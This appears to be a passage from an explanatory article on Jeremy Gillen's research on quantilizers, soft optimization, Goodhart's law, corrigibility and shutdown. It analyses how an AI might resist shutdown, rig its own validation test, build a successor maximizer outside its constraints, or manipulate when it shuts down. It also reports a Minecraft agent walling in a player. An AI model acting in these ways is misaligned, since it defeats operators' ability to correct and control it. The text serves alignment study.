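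The language-model experiment supports the same conclusion. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total KL budget fixed, the divergence per token fell. Yet empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The agent used most of its budget early on to switch to silence, and staying silent then added very little divergence. Cohen and colleagues advised developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

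Sampling a complete plan in advance is impractical because the system has to react to what happens. Gillen's solution was to define one distribution over whole plans and sample from it one step at a time, conditioning each step on the earlier ones. Suppose a plan starts with action A or action B, and people choose each half the time. The system keeps the top 10% of whole plans, which include 15% of the plans that start with A and 5% of those that start with B.

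| First action | Base probability | New probability | Rise at first step | Rise for the kept continuations | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 1.5 times | 6.7 times | 10 times |
| B | 50% | 25% | 0.5 times | 20 times | 10 times |

The system can be more selective after B because B has become less likely. Overall, each kept plan becomes ten times as likely, just as if the system had drawn the whole plan at once. Gillen added that a planner could sample the steps in any convenient order, such as backward from the goal.

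A commenter doubted that this would help, since a distribution over policies might rarely split into separate steps without approximation. But the chain rule of probability always gives an exact split. The probability of any plan is the probability of its first step, times the probability of its second step given the first, and so on. Those probabilities are hard to compute. In the table, the system needed the share of plans starting with A that would pass the cutoff, which was 15%. With 20 steps and ten options at each, there are 10^20 plans to consider.

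Approximations are risky because their errors also multiply. If a system overestimates each conditional probability along a path by 10%, that path becomes 1.6 times too likely over five steps and about 14,000 times too likely over a hundred. Gillen hoped to prove that some approximate splits leave q nearly unchanged, but he hadn't worked on it yet. Failing that, he suggested rejection sampling, in which the system drafts plans from the approximate distribution and discards some at random to correct the probabilities. This works while the system is still planning, but it can't undo steps the system has already taken.

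The remedy also applies only to a single plan. A system that makes a new plan each day at q = 0.1 can again make a five-day route to disaster 100,000 times as likely. Gillen accepted that soft optimizers might "drift off the rails" over time. He expected people to use the first very capable one to help find a more permanent solution to alignment, which would limit how long they had to rely on it.

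### The AI Safety Camp report

In the first half of 2023, Gillen worked on the foundations of soft optimization with a team at AI Safety Camp, a program of remote research projects. In their June report, they ask what kind of knowledge about the true utility would make it a mistake to maximize expected utility.

They concluded that with ideal beliefs, maximizing expected utility is never a mistake. Suppose true utilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. An action with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected true utility of only 2, because on average half of a high score is error. An agent that knows this can discount every score and choose the action with the highest corrected value. It may still be unlucky, but it won't be disappointed on average, so Goodhart's law does no further damage.

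The true utility to expect from a high proxy score depends on how common extreme errors are. The team calculated it for generalized normal distributions, which have an adjustable shape parameter. A value of 2 gives the ordinary bell curve, and smaller values make extreme results more common. In most cases, expected true utility rose without limit as the proxy value rose. It did not only when the errors' shape parameter was at most 1 and smaller than that of the true utilities. This fits the proofs by Kwa and colleagues, which cover selection by a high proxy score as well as KL penalties. Quantilizing is selection of this kind, so it does not protect against extreme errors if designers keep lowering q.

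In another example, the typical size of the error varied from action to action. Expected true utility was then highest at modest proxy values and fell back toward the average at very high ones. An ideal agent would skip the highest-scoring actions, as Gillen's rule sometimes does, but it would not need to choose at random.

The team didn't think a real agent could have such beliefs. Specifying a correct prior (the beliefs an agent starts with) is very difficult, and the best-looking actions tend to lie where designers have the least data. The exact calculation may also require too much computation. An agent that maximizes expected utility under estimated beliefs is maximizing a proxy for the ideal calculation, so Goodhart's law applies again. If the agent is given beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are, those added beliefs have the same problem.

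They illustrated this with a mix of safe actions, whose proxy values track the true utility closely, and unsafe actions, whose proxy values are only weakly related to it. An agent that knew which was which could avoid the unsafe ones. Suppose true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, as before, and the agent believes every proxy error has a standard deviation of 0.5, when for unsafe actions it is really 3. The agent will expect a true utility of 3.2 from an unsafe action with a proxy value of 4, and 0.8 from a safe action with a proxy value of 1. It will choose the unsafe action, whose true utility is only 0.4 on average.

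This is a better argument for soft optimization than a general appeal to uncertainty, because an agent with good beliefs can allow for uncertainty while maximizing. Soft optimization is useful when the designers have reason to distrust the agent's beliefs. Gillen's ϕ is also an estimated belief, but his rule checks it against data from ordinary policies and optimizes less if ϕ does badly. The team had not yet compared soft optimization with ordinary maximization in experiments.

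### Crowding at the threshold

The report also contains a geometric result about quantilizers. Suppose each option is a point in d-dimensional space, the base distribution is roughly uniform near the best point, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from that point. The options the quantilizer keeps, those with a loss below t, then fill a volume proportional to t^(d/2). In two dimensions, 1% of them have a loss between 0.99t and t. With d = 1,000, the share is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%, so the quantilizer almost always picks an option that only just qualifies.

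Under these assumptions, stronger optimization gains very little. The threshold is proportional to q^(2/d), so with d = 1,000, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the loss by less than 0.5% but raises the cap on hidden costs tenfold. The team doubted that this geometry describes real sets of actions. It suits neural network parameters, which are lists of numbers, but actions such as buying an index fund and crashing the market may have no meaningful distance between them.

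## 2024 to 2026: hard tasks, shutdown and corrigibility

In January 2023, Gillen hoped that a softly optimizing assistant could help researchers solve the alignment problem. He had limited jobs in mind, such as running an experiment or solving a math problem. Designers would give the system examples of people doing the job well and badly, with a human rating of each outcome. The system would avoid outcomes unlike its examples, so the designers wouldn't have to think of every possible disaster.

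Gillen later came to see alignment as harder. In April 2025, his forum profile carried a note saying that most of his writing from before mid-2023 did not represent his current views on the difficulty of alignment. He did not retract the mathematics of his rule in it, and the mathematics doesn't depend on those views. The note was no longer there in June 2026.

### The belief Gillen retracted

In a short post, Gillen wrote that he no longer believed that a language model was a simulator of human writing with no goals of its own, and that only reinforcement learning (training by reward) could make it dangerous. He had thought that a small amount of fine-tuning would leave the model close to a simulator, so it would probably stay safe even as a superhuman research assistant. He had said this in a public talk to people learning about alignment. The post doesn't mention quantilizers, but they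 rely on a similar idea, that a system is safer if it stays close to ordinary behavior.

Gillen wrote that his main mistake was to assume that what held for current models would hold for models capable of superhuman research. Research keeps producing new obstacles, and a system can get past them only if it chooses actions based on their consequences. Such a system must be goal-directed to some degree, even if it was trained with little reinforcement learning. Gillen also gave up the idea that language models are simulators. A true simulation of a person would have that person's goals, but developers aren't trying to build one, and their models would be much less competent if they did. The simulation would also have to stay faithful to the person while the system learned new things and reflected on them. This is a problem for his 2023 suggestion to use a human imitator as the base distribution.

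One critic in the thread called the new view "wrong-er" than the old one. The critic argued that if AI systems could safely do a great deal of human-level safety research, the dangers of superhuman systems would matter less, and cited an estimate that the developer of a model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. Gillen replied that his argument also applies at the human level. The copies might be like a small civilization with its own goals, and people would have to persuade it to work on human problems. Or they might be tools that can finish well-defined tasks but can't direct research, in which case the shortage of human research leaders would limit progress. The critic expected people mostly to review the work, with AI assistance, and saw less need for detailed human direction.

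### Why hard tasks call for a very small q

Gillen had already made the argument at length with Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024). They define a hard task as one with a vast number of possible sequences of actions, only a tiny share of which succeed. People can describe the outcome they want from such a task but not the steps, and the obstacles are varied and new. Their examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

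Nobody can give an AI a ready-made response to every obstacle in such a task, so it has to work out, as obstacles arise, which actions will still lead to the outcome. Barnett and Gillen conclude that the AI will behave roughly like an agent pursuing a goal, though it may also follow other constraints and need not pursue the goal perfectly.

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A commenter argued that Barnett and Gillen had been wrong to treat novel science as dangerous, because the systems behind the proof had apparently behaved well. This is evidence that an AI can do very hard research without behaving harmfully, but it is weaker evidence about projects such as curing cancer, where the obstacles are more varied and a computer can't check the answer.

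Barnett and Gillen don't discuss quantilizers, but combining their argument with Taylor's bound suggests a problem. Suppose ordinary behavior completes a task with probability s. A quantilizer can raise this to at most s/q, so reliable success requires a q of about s or less. For a harm with base probability h, the bound on its risk is then about h/s or more, so the guarantee depends on how much rarer the harm is than success.

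| Success under γ | q needed for reliable success | Highest base rate of harm that keeps the bound at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 in 100 million |

In the last row, the bound no longer excludes a harm with a base rate of one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the base rate is below one in 100 million, designers would need to observe about 300 million trials without the harm. Even fairly ordinary tasks can be this hard. If a project involves 20 independent choices and ordinary behavior gets each right half the time, it gets all 20 right about once in a million tries.

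The actual risk may be much lower than the bound. If the proxy identifies success perfectly and q equals s, the quantilizer keeps exactly the policies that succeed. Its risk is then the share of those policies that also cause harm, which could be small however hard the task is. But Taylor's bound doesn't specify that share, and ordinary behavior includes very few successes from which to estimate it.

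A base distribution over the behavior of whole research organizations would need less optimization than one over the behavior of individuals, because teams of scientists do complete hard projects. But the imitator would then have to stay accurate through years of new discoveries, and Gillen thinks nobody is building that kind of simulation.

Another commenter on Gillen's short post compared scaffolding (software that has a language model check and revise its own work) to best-of-N sampling, where the average quality of the result grows only with the logarithm of N. The commenter argued that if a model is far below human level at research, no reasonable amount of resampling will close the gap, so developers will need a more capable model and Gillen's concern will apply again. The critic replied that step-by-step reasoning and access to papers extend what a model can do, and that most research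 combines existing ideas anyway.

Carey saw a similar weakness in treating language models as quantilizers. Models such as GPT-3 produce human-like text, but the effective q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, the bound allows an expected cost up to a billion times that of ordinary human text.

Gillen doubted that it would be enough to use quantilizers only for easier tasks, where q can be larger. In a reply included in *All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that every task he knew of that would sufficiently reduce existential risk was "really hard".

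### Shutdown and corrigibility

Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its operators correct, modify or shut it down, is separate from soft optimization. Nothing in the quantilizer's design makes it accept shutdown. It inherits any tendency to resist from the base distribution, and can make resistance up to 1/q times as likely.

A hard task might need a q of one in a million. If ordinary behavior includes resisting shutdown one time in 10,000, the bound gives no protection at that q. The proxy then determines whether the probability of resistance gets close to the limit. A system that keeps running can often get more done, so policies that resist may rank near the top. Designers could make the proxy favor accepting shutdown, but they would then be relying on the proxy to be right about shutdown too.

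An AI that imitates people may be a poor starting point here. Replying to Gillen, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, pointed out that people have drives that science doesn't require, including a desire to stop others from interrupting them. Kwa found this hopeful, because an AI might be able to do science without such drives. But an AI that imitates people could copy those drives.

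Gillen's version keeps the proxy ϕ fixed during deployment, so if an operator tries to switch the system off, the system also can't learn from this that its goal may be wrong.

### Whether a quantilizer would remain one

A shutdown mechanism also does little good if the system has already built a successor without one. An agent is reflectively stable if it tends to keep its way of making decisions when it can modify itself or build another agent. In his January 2023 post, Gillen warned that a quantilizer might lack this property and create a maximizer.

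The usual argument for instability starts with an agent that chooses at random between two plans with expected utilities of 10 and 8. Its average is 9, so by its own standard it would do better to rewrite itself to always choose the first plan. The same holds for any agent that maximizes a single utility function, unless all the plans it chooses among are equally good.

Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to use attainable utility, Alex Turner's measure of how well an agent could achieve various goals. Designers would penalize policies that gain much more power than they expect a quantilizer to have. The penalty would also have to count the power of any successor the system builds, or the system could avoid the penalty by building one.

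A commenter replied that quantilizers can be reflectively stable and pointed to forthcoming work by Alex Appel, an alignment researcher. In *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, Appel replaced the single utility function with a set of them. The agent judges each way of choosing by the lowest expected utility it gets under any function in the set. If the set contains every function whose distance from the proxy, averaged over γ, is within some limit, the best choice is to quantilize, as Taylor and Kosoy had already shown.

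In a small example, two actions each have a base probability of 1/2 and a proxy value of 1, and the average error is at most 0.1. If the agent always takes the first action, all the error could fall on that action and reach 0.2, so the guaranteed utility is 0.8. If the agent takes each action half the time, the guarantee is 0.9 wherever the error falls. Every fixed choice has a worse guarantee, so the agent has a reason to keep its randomness.

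The agent must also update its set of utility functions as it learns. Appel gave an update rule under which rewriting itself to pursue another goal never looks better from the agent's original point of view. A drawback is that the update depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

The result doesn't remove Gillen's concern. One commenter on Appel's post argued that an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the bound on average error holds. A policy that builds a harmful optimizer must then have a very low base probability, or its error would violate the bound. Such a bound is hard to get because simple base distributions don't clearly separate these policies from others.

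If policies that build a maximizer make up 0.1% of the base distribution and rank above all the others, they are 10% of the policies a quantilizer keeps at q = 0.01 and all of them at q = 0.001. Hard tasks make this worse because they require a small q, and building a powerful optimizer may be one of the easiest ways to complete them.

The commenter suggested drawing simple, cautious boundaries around familiar situations and letting the worst case be much worse outside them. This could discourage a system from building unfamiliar successors. But the commenter acknowledged that a system that judges whole histories this way would also have an incentive to stop people from bringing about unfamiliar situations. That would make it less corrigible.

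### Detecting a bad goal and shutting down

In January 2025, Gillen proposed a way for an agent to shut itself down when it finds that its goal is badly specified. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* starts from an analogy with overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but fails on new data. Developers detect overfitting with validation data kept out of training. Gillen wanted to do the same with goals by describing the desired outcome in more ways than necessary and holding some back.

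His simpler example is a request for coffee. The target goal is that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The validation goal includes normal use of water and energy, no loud noises, no change in the number of visitors, roughly normal spending, and use of the kettle in the kitchen. The system first makes a plan using only the target goal, then checks it against the validation goal. A plan to pay a stranger to bring a cup from a café would meet the target goal but fail the checks on visitors, spending and the kettle.

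Designers could ruin this test by rewriting the target until some plan passes. More seriously, a planner that knows about the test may treat it as one more obstacle. Gillen therefore built the test into the agent's goal, which becomes "g if g is correctly specified, else shut down", where g is the target goal. Before acting, the agent works out what plan it would make if it pursued g alone. It pursues g if that plan would pass validation and shuts down otherwise.

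The proposal requires the agent to run this imagined planner without revealing the test to it. The planner must believe that its plan will be carried out directly, or it will design the plan to pass the test. Gillen thought this was feasible because game-playing systems already predict opponents who don't know they are in a simulation. The agent must also treat the correctness of g as a fact it can discover but not change, like something in the past. Gillen acknowledged that specifying such a belief in an advanced AI could be very difficult. He told a commenter that designers would first need to understand the AI's algorithm well enough to modify it directly.

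As a backup, he suggested giving shutdown a higher utility than success. Suppose the design has gone wrong and the agent can change whether g counts as correct. If success is worth 1 and shutdown 0.8, the agent will rig the test to pass, but if shutdown is worth 1.2, it will rig the test to fail and shut down.

Quantilizers have a smaller part in Gillen's writing in this period than in 2023. He mentions them as a counterpart of regularization, the main way to reduce overfitting directly. His new method instead detects the problem after the system has made a plan. A base distribution can also be used to measure how normal a plan is. In his other example, an AI has to copy a strawberry down to its cells, and part of the target goal is for the plan to be about as normal as the designers expect.

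Gillen wrote that the scheme was a narrower patch for Goodhart's law, not an attempt to solve corrigibility. The agent shuts down because its own test fails, so the scheme gives it no reason to comply if the test passes and an operator still wants to stop the agent.

### Objections to the shutdown proposal

One commenter argued that the method would also tend to block inventive solutions, because whether people call a surprising plan clever or a case of Goodhart's law depends on whether they like the result. Gillen replied that the two differ in whether the plan exploits a gap between the specified goal and what the designers want. The validation goal should contain only things the designers want, so a clever plan that achieves those things would pass.

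The commenter then distinguished checks that describe what people want from checks that describe how they expect the job to be done. Only the second kind rules out inventive solutions, and Gillen agreed that his post may have included too many checks of that kind. The kettle requirement looks like an example, since a user might be happy with coffee from a café. The two also agreed that a shutdown should prompt the people in charge to find out what went wrong with the goal.

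Another commenter thought that the agent would interfere with the test, because it would normally prefer either passing or failing. The commenter proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between its plan passing and its plan failing. If an agent with complete preferences prefers plan A+ to plan A, it can't be indifferent both between A+ and shutdown and between A and shutdown, so in at least one case it has a reason to influence the result.

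Gillen answered with the example of a medical test. A patient may hope for a negative result but won't tamper with the test, because the true result determines what to do next. The commenter objected that this works only if the agent already wants what people want. Gillen replied that the conditional goal makes the information useful even when g is badly specified.

To see when Gillen's answer works, suppose g has a 50% chance of being correct, and the agent gets a utility of 1 for pursuing a correct g or for shutting down when g is wrong, and 0 otherwise. An honest test guarantees it 1, while a test rigged to pass gives it 0.5 on average. The agent therefore prefers the honest test, as long as rigging the test doesn't change whether g counts as correct. If it does, the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

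Gillen also doubted that incomplete preferences would prevent manipulation. In a September 2024 exchange that he reposted, he criticized a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents with no preference between shutting down and continuing. He imagined an agent that gets lucky 90% of the time and shuts down half the time whether or not it is lucky. It gets a good outcome 45% of the time, a bad outcome 5% of the time and shutdown 50% of the time. It can do better by always shutting down when unlucky and only 44.4% of the time when lucky. Shutdown is still 50% likely overall, but the good outcome rises to 50% and the bad one disappears. The agent has manipulated when it shuts down, although it has no preference between shutting down and continuing. His correspondent pointed out that Thornley had already acknowledged this kind of case as a limitation.

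In another comment on the 2025 proposal, a reader suggested that language models might be easier to align because language specifies meanings in many overlapping ways. Gillen agreed that current models didn't really produce extreme solutions, plausibly because they favor normal behavior and "kinda quantilize by default", but he wasn't sure this would hold for more creative models. Another commenter replied that it already didn't hold in Minecraft, where a model asked to protect a player kept building walls around them. Gillen conceded the point and said that such agents were, at least to some extent, among the more creative models he had in mind.
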